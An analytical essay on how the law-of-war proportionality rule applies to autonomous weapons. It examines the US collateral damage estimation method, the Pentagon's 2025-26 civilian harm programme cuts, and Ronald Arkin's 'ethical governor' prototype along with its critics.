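# Proportionality judgement in the design of autonomous weapons, and why it is discussed less than distinction

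## What the proportionality rule asks, and how it differs from distinction

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. One of its basic rules, distinction, requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Once an attacker has found such a target, the rule of proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders and their staffs apply both rules every day, and both still bind a commander who uses an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Engineers have a fairly clear idea of what a machine would need to recognise a tank, but it is much less clear what it would need to judge whether destroying the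 tank is worth several civilian lives.

### The rule in the treaties

The main written source of the proportionality rule is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate if it may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian property, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) uses the same formula and requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching such an attack. When an attack aimed at a lawful target also harms civilians, lawyers call the result incidental harm and soldiers call it collateral damage.

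The rule also binds states outside the Protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has identified it as customary law for wars between states and internal conflicts, as Gisel records in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*. Gisel's report came out of a 2016 meeting in Quebec of about twenty military, academic and government experts, and it collects many interpretations of the rule's wording from courts, manuals and scholars.

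Article 57 also contains the wider duties known as precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid incidental harm or at least minimise it, and they must warn civilians where circumstances permit. Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive, so the proportionality judgement continues after the order to attack. Article 57(3) requires attackers to choose the objective that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar military advantage.

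The duty to minimise harm is separate from proportionality. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, states that an attacker must take steps to reduce civilian harm whether or not the expected harm is excessive. An attack that would kill one civilian and win a battle might therefore easily satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful, because a smaller bomb or an hour's wait would have spared that civilian without reducing the military advantage.

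Criminal law covers fewer attacks than the Protocol does. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the incidental harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. This crime exists only for international armed conflicts. Opinio Juris' *Proportionality Under the Rome Statute* (2006), a post on an international law blog, treats "clearly" as a minor change that matters when harm and advantage are nearly equal, and "overall" as a major one, because the court must then weigh the harm against the gain from the attack as a whole. The effect of "overall" may be smaller than the post suggests, since ten states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, declared on ratifying the Protocol that they already read "military advantage" this way. Even so, an attack can breach the Protocol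 without being a crime under the Statute, so a designer who used the Statute as the specification would be building to the looser standard.

The word "proportionality" also appears in the law on whether a state may go to war at all, which is a separate question from targeting.

### Harm, advantage and excess

To apply the rule, the attacker estimates the incidental harm, assesses the military advantage, and then judges whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

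The estimate of harm is the most factual of these. It depends on who and what is near the target, the time of day, and the weapon's effects at that distance. It also has to include reverberating effects, the indirect harm from an attack, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike cuts the city's power. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, sets no limit of time or distance on these effects, provided that the attack causes them and they are reasonably foreseeable. Lawyers have not settled what else should be counted. The experts in Quebec discussed illness, mental harm, economic loss and displacement as contested cases, along with the loss to civilians when an attacker destroys something that an army and a town both use. So even this estimate requires someone to decide what to include before any calculation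 can start.

Military advantage is harder to define, because it depends on what the attacker is trying to do. It must be "concrete and direct", which the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, quoted by Gisel, defines as substantial and relatively close. Under a British military manual, the gain must be identifiable and quantifiable, and "some pious hope" of improvement in the long run is not enough. Purely political, economic or psychological benefits do not count, and neither does damage to the population's morale.

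Within those limits, sources disagree about what counts as military advantage. The 1987 commentary accepts only ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened, while a later manual on air and missile warfare from Harvard University accepts any consequence that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's. The US Department of Defense counts better security for the attacking force as an advantage. But a majority of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, in the case they were discussing, left the preservation of the attacker's own forces out of the weighing and considered it only when asking which precautions were feasible. Prosecutors in the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina argued that a target's abstract value must be adjusted for the likelihood of destroying or neutralising the target. On that view, a strike with a poor chance of success justifies less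 harm than a near-certain one against the same object.

The question that causes the most difficulty for a machine is how much of a military operation to consider when assessing the advantage of an attack. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais. These were useful targets in themselves, but the main purpose was to persuade the Germans that the invasion would come there. Someone assessing one of those bridges without knowing about the deception would have missed most of the advantage. Most writers Gisel cites accept that the advantage of an attack may be assessed as a whole, so long as the attack is a finite operation with defined limits. At least one would go further and count the advantage of the entire military campaign. Critics reply that this would leave the words "concrete and direct" without any effect.

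The law supplies no scale for the last step, judging whether the harm is excessive. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) described this as comparing "unlike quantities and values". An Israeli military manual states that there is no set formula and that the matter is one of degree. What counts as excessive also depends on the military advantage, so heavy civilian losses may be lawful if the advantage is very large, and a single death may be excessive if the advantage is trivial. The 1987 commentary offers some guidance, observing that some cases leave no room for doubt and that the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason to hesitate. A programmer could encode that preference as a tie-break, but the program would still have to distinguish doubtful cases from clear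 ones.

### What the commander knew at the time

The attacker takes all three steps before the attack, using the information available at the time. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from that information. The ICTY used similar terms in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial of the Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. Its test is whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, drawing sensibly on the facts at hand, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

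Because the treaty's words are "expected" and "anticipated", the actual outcome does not determine whether a strike was lawful. A strike that kills thirty people in a cellar may be lawful if no reasonable inquiry would have found them, and a strike may be unlawful even if nobody dies because the residents happened to be away. Ignorance is only a limited excuse, since the rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to gather the information they need.

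In the Galić case, the ICTY applied the proportionality test to the shelling of a football tournament in Dobrinja, a district of Sarajevo. The crowd numbered about 200 people, many of them children. It also included soldiers, who made up half of the victims. A majority of the judges still found that, when the attack was planned, it would clearly have been expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. In stating this finding, they gave the rough size of the crowd but did not quantify the military advantage. However, this was an easy case and offers little help with close ones.

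The Elements of Crimes, which sets out what prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must prove, also requires for a conviction that the perpetrator personally made the value judgement about excess. A court evaluates that judgement on the information the perpetrator had. If software did the weighing, it is not obvious which person would meet this requirement.

### A tank beside an apartment block

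Suppose an enemy tank is standing beside an inhabited apartment block. Under distinction, the attacker has to establish what the object is. The ICRC classes tanks, like warships and military radars, as military objectives by nature, because their contribution to the enemy's military action varies little with circumstances. An attacker who aims at the tank with a weapon accurate enough to hit it complies with distinction, normally at any time during the battle.

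Under proportionality, the attacker must decide whether destroying the tank now is worth the expected harm to the residents. On Monday the tank covers a bridge that the attacker's brigade must cross at dawn. On Tuesday the plan changes, and the brigade crosses ten kilometres upstream. By Wednesday the tank has not moved, the same families are at home and the expected harm is unchanged, but most of the advantage of destroying the tank has gone. A strike that a reasonable commander could have ordered on Monday may now be excessive. A camera pointed at the tank would not detect this difference, because it comes from a change in the attacker's own plan.

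The duty to take precautions applies separately to the same scene. If the tank is likely to drive into open country within the hour, and waiting brings no disadvantage, the attacker should wait. If destroying a second tank, in an empty field, would open the bridge just as well, the attacker should choose that one under Article 57(3).

Distinction is often harder than it is with a tank. Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hotel can become a military objective while troops are using it and lose that status when they leave. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection only while doing so, and a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains it, sometimes within seconds. The ICRC holds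 that these judgements, too, cannot be fully reduced to a formula. But they mostly concern the target, its use and its conduct, and closer observation will often help. Proportionality always requires knowledge of the target's surroundings and the attacker's plan as well.

### Which weapons are autonomous

States had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system when Bruun, Bo and Goussac wrote *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but their working definition and the ICRC's agree in substance. A person activates the weapon, which then selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that matches a target profile, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Mines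 fit the definition, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target, and the close-in guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. A weapon that fires by default still counts if a human supervisor can override it. The definition excludes missiles that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that somebody has already chosen.

Decision-support systems are also outside it. These programs inform or recommend targeting decisions, for instance by proposing targets or predicting blast damage, but a human makes the decision. The same damage model could advise an officer or run inside a weapon, and only in the first case does a person consider its estimate before committing to the particular strike. How sophisticated the software is therefore has little to do with whether it counts as decision support.

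Bruun and colleagues point out that the people who configure and deploy an autonomous weapon may not know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the strike. The last human judgement may come at activation, hours or days earlier, which is why the ICRC wants users to assess every possible strike in advance. Suppose a commander releases such a weapon on Monday to destroy tanks near a bridge before a crossing, but the plan changes and the crossing takes place elsewhere. If nobody recalls the weapon, it can still destroy a tank beside an apartment block on Wednesday, when doing so no longer helps the crossing.

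## The US method for estimating civilian harm before a strike

The estimate of harm is the first of three steps in a proportionality judgement, and the one armed forces have gone furthest in turning into a calculation. The United States uses a standard procedure, the collateral damage estimation methodology, to predict the incidental harm from using a given weapon on a given target. The rules are in CJCSI 3160.01, an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. One edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), became public under the freedom of information law and sets out the arithmetic in enough detail for an outsider to follow.

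### Five levels of assessment

The method is based on a collateral effects radius, which a technical group publishes for each weapon. This is the distance within which the risk to people or buildings is too high to accept. Analysts draw a circle with this radius around the target or the aimpoint and check whether anyone or anything protected lies inside. If not, the result is "low" and the assessment stops. Otherwise, the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which uses a more specific radius and usually restricts how the attacker may carry out the strike.

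| Level | What the analyst asks | Restrictions if the result is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could almost any conventional US weapon harm something protected here? | None |
| 2 | Could a precision-guided weapon? | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Could this particular warhead or shell, with this fuze? | That weapon and fuze |
| 4 | Could the blast damage nearby buildings, given how they are built? | That weapon, usually set to burst underground or inside the target |
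| 5 | How many civilian casualties would the strike cause? | That weapon and, where it matters, a time of day |

At Level 1, the analyst also confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst then asks whether civilians use the target too, and whether hitting it could release toxic chemicals or cause a flood.

At the first three levels, "low" means that an unprotected person in a summer uniform, standing on open ground outside the circle, has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, the standard is less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings from blast, because the method assumes that civilians are indoors and that falling masonry is the main danger to them. The first four levels do not include a casualty estimate, so a strike that passes at Level 2 goes ahead without one, though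 with a restriction on the weapon.

### The casualty formula

Level 5 produces a number. For each affected building, the analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. A building gets 1.0 if any part of it lies within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. The population density comes from a table that lists types of building, such as apartments, schools and hospitals, with separate figures for day, night and special events. Each regional command fills in the table for its own region.

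The apartment block beside the tank measures 100 by 50 feet and has four floors, for a total of 20,000 square feet. A quarter of it, or 5,000 square feet, lies within the weapon's radius. Using invented densities, if the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, and the near wall is in the inner half of the circle, the estimate is 20 casualties at night and 10 by day. If a different weapon reached the same quarter of the block with only the outer half of its circle, the estimate would fall to five at night and three by day, rounded up from 2.5.

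The analyst then compares the estimate with a casualty threshold set for the operation. With a threshold of 12, the strike by day would count as "low" and the strike at night as "high", so the analyst would add the restriction "day attack only". A strike rated "low" at this threshold can still be one that the military expects to cause ten civilian casualties. A strike that exceeds the threshold at every hour needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that power.

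### What a computer can work out

Much of this is suitable for software. Weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based models supply the data on blast, fragments and crater debris. The radius also allows for inaccuracy. The method combines the weapon's delivery error with the error in locating the target by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of three and four metres give a total error of five. Published values are rounded up as a precaution. Analysts can also enter the construction type of a nearby building, or choose "unknown" and get an average value.

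The work is routine enough to be taught in a short course. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes five days of training, after which students qualify as analysts if they score at least 80 per cent on a practical and a written examination. They get 90 minutes for the practical part if they use an electronic worksheet and 105 minutes if they use a calculator. The course also introduces accredited software that automates the estimates.

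People still supply many of the inputs. An imagery analyst decides, if there is time, whether a structure is a home or an animal pen. Someone has to watch a market or a mosque long enough to learn when it is crowded. In the field, an aircrew or a forward observer may make a quick verbal estimate instead, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. An autonomous weapon that finds its own targets would often work under similar time pressure, using whatever information its sensors and stored tables could provide.

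### What the method leaves out

The method's largest gap is that it excludes passing cars, pedestrians and anyone else whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. Analysts should account for a crowd at a football match if intelligence reveals it, but the estimate does not include a family driving past the target.

The method also does not cover weapons that malfunction or secondary explosions, such as from fuel or ammunition stored at the target. Its standard data are based on rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that effects may reach significantly further on flat, open ground. The method is not required for direct-fire weapons such as tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft cannon. It would therefore not be required for a ground robot armed with a machine gun, although the legal rule of proportionality would still apply to every burst the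 robot fired.

The method counts only some reverberating effects. Specialist agencies can model a toxic plume or a burst dam, and analysts add the resulting casualties to the total. Power lines count as protected objects, but the worksheet has no entry for patients who die because a hospital has lost its electricity. In *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, agrees that such deaths must count. He thinks the problem is manageable because power stations and waterworks rarely move, so staff could load their locations into the weapon with restrictions on attacking them. That would keep the weapon away from the most dangerous sites, but it would not provide an estimate of the harm when a commander wants to strike one anyway.

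Population data are another weak point. The method uses standard maximum population densities for each type of building and activity, adjusted to local customs, but war can empty one district and overcrowd the next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that there is no precise way to predict civilian demographics, and they tell staff never to present the estimate as a precise casualty count. Imagery can also be out of date. The 2009 edition of their *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* required commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The 2015 edition lets analysts use older imagery if they tell the commander about the additional risk.

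These are all errors in the estimate, but misidentifying the target is more serious because it makes the estimate irrelevant. A footnote in the 2015 edition cites feedback from operations that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". The procedure stops if nobody has identified the target, but it cannot detect a wrong identification. Suppose intelligence officers label a family's house as a command post. The worksheet counts civilians in the surrounding buildings, but counts those in the target itself only if analysts know that civilians use it or that human shields are inside. The estimate would therefore omit the family, however good the blast model was. By that account, most collateral damage incidents result from failures in distinction and in the duty to verify targets, which occur before anyone estimates the harm.

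### How accurate the estimates have been

In principle, an investigator could test the method simply by comparing the estimate for each strike with the number of civilians later found dead or injured, and looking for a pattern across many strikes. No such comparison appears to be public. An article in the trade publication Defense Daily makes a case for recalibrating the method. This could help whether the estimates are too high, leading commanders to hold back from strikes they could lawfully make, or too low, leading to strikes that kill more civilians than expected.

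The Pentagon says the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, Defense Daily also reported. These updates do not necessarily test the casualty figures. Engineers can confirm that a bomb throws fragments as far as the table predicts without checking how many people were in the building.

Casualty totals alone cannot show how accurate the method is. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in 2025, a count that excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Without the pre-strike estimates for comparison, the deaths could reflect a poor method, a good method given wrong targets, or harm that commanders expected and accepted. Anyone who installed the method in a weapon would be relying on a model whose error, measured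 in number of people, is not publicly known.

### Canning's argument and the missing half of the rule

John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, argued that a machine must be able to estimate collateral damage, since the military already has a working procedure for it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin included a harm estimator in his own design for an ethical weapon.

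Canning has a good case about the estimate of harm, because a computer can run a procedure that a student can learn in a week and carry out with a calculator. Some of the procedure even suits a weapon that chooses when to strike. For a moving target, analysts may draw the radius around the buildings along its likely route instead of around the vehicle, which gives a map of places where a strike would count as "high". A weapon could carry this map and not strike inside the marked zones. Zając calls this kind of estimation "physics, not ethics", and notes that even sceptics of autonomous weapons accept that a machine could do it in its basic form. He adds that whoever makes the estimate need not be the one who judges whether the harm is excessive.

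That separation also limits Canning's argument. The formula uses floor area, population density and a casualty factor, but not military advantage. For the tank beside the apartment block, the estimate for a daytime strike is ten casualties whether or not the brigade still needs the bridge, but the lawfulness of the strike may depend on that need.

The instruction lists five questions to answer before any strike. The last is whether the collateral effects are excessive in relation to the expected military advantage and whether the decision must go to a higher commander. But the appendix on Level 5, where analysts are supposed to answer that question, keeps only the part about the higher commander, which they answer by comparing the estimate with the threshold. The method thus determines who must judge whether the effects are excessive and leaves the judgement to that person. A strike can be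 disproportionate even below the threshold if the target has little military value, and can be lawful above it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the estimate is only one input to the commander's decision, alongside the operation's objectives, the law of war and the risk to friendly forces, and that other factors may outweigh it. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' centre for doctrine, likewise presents collateral damage estimation as a decision-support tool. The precedent therefore supports a machine that estimates how many people a strike is likely to hurt and passes the estimate to a commander or another part of its own software. It provides no model for a machine that weighs the estimate against the other factors and decides whether to strike.

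### The method and the civilian harm programme in 2025 and 2026

The method is still in use. The Joint Targeting School bases its 2026 course on an edition dated 31 July 2024, which keeps the five levels. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material, as does a NATO centre in Britain.

The wider effort to improve the inputs to the estimates has fared worse. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the plan called for deeper preparation before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. It also provided for "red teams", independent groups whose work includes challenging the identification of targets. These measures addressed two of the method's main weaknesses, its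 use of static population tables and its dependence on the target being correctly identified.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, senior officials proposed cutting back or abolishing the programme's main institutions. In March, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that employees had learned the policy office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which handled training and procedures, would close. Staff left and the steering committee stopped meeting. By the end of September 2025, the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives.

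The Army also stopped funding a data platform that was due to open in October 2025 with standard records of civilian harm. Those records could have provided the missing data on outcomes to compare with the estimates. In *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) adds that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work of its reduced civilian protection staff.

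Allam says the programme ended in 2025, but the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Secretary had announced no decision on the proposals as of April 2026. Federal law still requires both the centre and a policy on civilian casualties, and the inspectors warned that the department may not be complying with that policy. The Joint Staff disagreed, saying the department's components were still meeting their statutory duties.

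Most commanders had wanted to keep at least part of the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave them three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or eliminate the programme. According to a ProPublica report carried by The Advocate, nine commands chose the 65 per cent cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme.

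Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that the cuts contributed to more civilian casualties. They point to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, 120 of them children. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. These are informed opinions, but they are hard to check because of the same lack of data that prevents a test of the method.

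In August 2026, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the program. The following month, a multinational group on civilian harm met at NATO headquarters. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

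## Arkin's ethical governor, 2007 to 2009

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to make the proportionality judgement that the US method leaves to a commander. His "ethical governor" compares the expected harm of an attack with the importance of the target and blocks the attack if the harm is too great.

The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. The project began with an opinion survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 56 per cent of respondents objected to autonomous robots taking human life, and 59 per cent thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Arkin published the design of the software in 2007. In 2009, he, Patrick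 Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype, which they had tested only on a simulated drone.

### The case for robots over soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin says he expects robots to break the law less often than soldiers do, though not to behave perfectly in war. His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army's medical service on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of the soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of all the troops thought every non-combatant should count as an insurgent. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

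Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might do better. It need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may eventually have better sensors than a person, and it has no fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency under stress to read new information as confirming what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and its presence might deter some of them.

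Most of this evidence concerns cruelty, panic and mistaken identity. The findings Arkin lists do not show how often officers approve strikes that would cause excessive harm, so they provide no human baseline for judging whether a machine would assess proportionality better. His points about information and self-protection are more relevant to proportionality. Better information could improve the estimate of harm. Since a robot has no crew, a commander who counts the safety of the attacking force as a military advantage would have less to weigh against civilian lives.

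### How the governor checks an attack

The governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the robot's weapons. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor can let it through, change it or block it. Arkin writes a proposed response as ρ. If ρ belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with ø, the null response, which means that the robot does not fire.

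To decide this, the governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (an area where the mission's orders allow the robot to use its weapons) or "the target is near a medical facility". It then compares these statements with a stored list of rules. Some are prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement (the military's own orders on when to use force). Others are obligations to attack, which come only from the rules of engagement. Changing the rules that represent the law of war requires "two-key" permission.

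The checks begin only if someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and a human has accepted responsibility. They then run in this order:

1. **Is the target sufficiently discriminated?** The sensors must classify the target, for example as a combatant, with a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot can try to get a better view.
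2. **Does the attack satisfy every prohibition?** A single violation blocks it.
3. **Does an obligation require the attack?** Permission alone is not enough, but one obligation is sufficient, such as a rule that the robot must engage enemy convoys.
4. **Is there a proportionate way to carry it out?** The governor looks for a weapon and a release position that would cause an acceptable level of harm.

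Arkin assumes that the technology for the first check will eventually exist. If the robot finds that a target has surrendered or is wounded, it holds its fire and notifies friendly forces to take the target prisoner.

The 2009 version of the main algorithm went straight from "optimize proportionality" to "engage target". A separate routine could report failure and block the shot, but the main algorithm did not show this. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) added the missing branch, in which a robot that cannot achieve proportionality does not engage the target and continues its mission.

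### The necessity table and the weapon search

For the proportionality step, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan drew up a table with five levels of military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and four levels of collateral damage (none, low, medium and high). At necessity 1, the robot may attack only if it expects no collateral damage. At 2, it may cause low damage, at 3 and 4 up to medium damage, and at 5 any level of damage.

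The governor uses this table when it searches for a way to attack. It begins with the weapon it rates most effective, given the target, the target's necessity score and the setting. For that weapon, it tries every release position that would neutralise the target, discards any that would violate a prohibition, and keeps the position with the lowest "carnage". If the table permits that much damage, the search ends and the robot may fire. If not, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not attack.

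The carnage figure includes damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly forces and enemy combatants, whereas the legal rule counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects. A search that counts enemy deaths as harm could select a position that kills fewer soldiers and more civilians, depending on how the software weights those deaths. The published algorithm does not give the weights.

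### A funeral and a convoy

In one simulated mission, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The legal text stored with this rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but the logical form the software applies forbids attacks on any target near such property, which is stricter and easier to program. The governor never reached the proportionality step, so the mission tested only whether it could follow a fixed prohibition.

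The other mission did test proportionality. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and it found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. One of its rules required it to attack convoys. The weapons' success rates and harm distances were invented. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance of success and could harm civilians within 20 feet. A GBU-12 had a 90 per cent chance and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet, combatants within 1,000 feet and buildings within 500 feet.

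The necessity score for the mission was 2, so the table allowed only low collateral damage. The governor rejected release positions for the GBU-12 that would have damaged the hospital, because damaging hospitals is prohibited. It also rejected positions that would have damaged the apartment building, because the target was not important enough to justify that damage. It then found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the occupants of the taxi. It classed this position as acceptable and allowed the drone to drop the bomb.

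This result depends on how the software counted the residents of the apartment building. If the bomb must explode within 1,000 feet of the convoy to destroy it, anyone within 1,000 feet of the convoy is also within 2,000 feet of the explosion, the radius for civilian casualties. The published description does not give the building's distance from the convoy. If it was less than 1,000 feet, the residents were inside that radius at every possible release position, and the software could have rated the damage as low only by treating the walls as protection.

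### Weaknesses in the proportionality step

At necessity 5, the table permits every level of collateral damage, so the governor could never rule an attack on such a target excessive. It would still search for the least harmful release position for its chosen weapon, and the prohibitions would still protect a hospital, but not an apartment building full of civilians. The table's "high" level has no upper limit, so an attack that would probably kill 50 civilians and one that would probably kill 5,000 get the same result.

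The search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that passes, so it may not find the least harmful option. In the convoy mission, it accepted the GBU-12 without checking the Hellfires. The missiles would have put nobody in the taxi at risk if it was more than 20 feet from where they would land. Four Hellfires, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of success, would have had a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. The duty to take precautions requires the attacker to consider the less harmful weapon, but the algorithm skips that comparison. A commander who made it could still reasonably decide that 59 per cent was too low and choose the bomb.

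The search also doesn't consider waiting, since it varies the weapon and the release position but not the time of the attack. If an attack passes the checks, the robot fires, even if the convoy would have driven clear of the taxi a minute later. Otherwise, the robot continues its mission and may get another chance.

The necessity score causes the greatest difficulty, because the governor cannot calculate it. Arkin confirmed in an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human assigns it. If a commander gives the tank beside the apartment block a score of 4 on Monday, and the software rates the expected harm as medium, the table permits the attack. By Wednesday, after the change in the crossing plan, the score should be 1, which would forbid the attack, but the governor will use the new score only if someone remembers to enter it.

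*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a "responsibility advisor", the part of Arkin's design that informs the operator before the weapon is deployed. Before a mission, the operator must read every obligation to use lethal force and accept each one by ticking a box. The explanations must cover how the system establishes military necessity and how it will determine a proportionate response. The operator can also see how expert ethicists judged similar missions in the past. If the robot later refuses to fire, two people can jointly override it, and military lawyers receive a report. This makes it clearer who is responsible, but the operator still approves a general policy before the mission, without knowing who will be in the taxi.

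Arkin, Ulam and Duncan call the values in the table "purely hypothetical", and they do not say how many casualties count as low, medium or high. The prototype therefore shows that software can apply a proportionality policy once someone has written it, but not how to write one. The software itself looks for a less destructive way to hit a chosen target, which is closer to the duty to minimise harm than to judging whether the harm is excessive. Arkin intended this emphasis and based the step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian casualties, not merely avoid intending them.

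### The critics and Arkin's replies

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, distinguishes an "easy" proportionality problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to reduce the harm from an attack by choosing and aiming the weapon well. The hard problem is to decide whether the expected military advantage justifies the attack. Sharkey (2012) points out in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that software might select a bomb that kills 50 children at a nearby school instead of 200, but someone still has to decide whether the target is worth 50 children's lives. He thinks Arkin's claims about proportionality concern only the easy problem.

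This is not quite fair to the prototype, since its table can rule out every available attack. But the table relies on a score that a human assigns and thresholds that its designers made up, so Sharkey is right that the hard problem remains unsolved.

He also calls the governor a "back-end system", meaning it depends entirely on information from sensors and recognition software that others have yet to develop. His claim that it has no inference engine is too strong, because the prototype used a simple logic interpreter to compare facts with rules. More importantly, he says it has no method for interpreting the law in a particular context or for resolving conflicts between laws in a new situation. A list of prohibitions works in the cemetery example because someone anticipated that case.

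Sharkey also objects to Arkin's language. Arkin's wider design includes an "ethical adaptor" that models guilt as a single number, which rises when the system registers an ethical violation. Above a set limit, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more honest name. He fears that words such as "guilt" and "compassion" will lead politicians and officers to believe that the machine can reason morally. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, his 2013 article with Lucy Suchman, extends the argument to the rules themselves. It cites Peter Asaro's view that proportionality is abstract, hard to quantify and dependent on subjective estimates of value, and concludes that such a principle is far from a specification for an algorithm.

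The criticism of the name is reasonable, but the mechanism could be useful. Arkin told Weng that if an attack causes more damage than the robot predicted, the adaptor should make the robot less likely to fire in similar circumstances. But the adaptor depends on someone finding out how many people died. It can only make the robot more cautious about firing, and it cannot determine whether the original limit on civilian harm was right.

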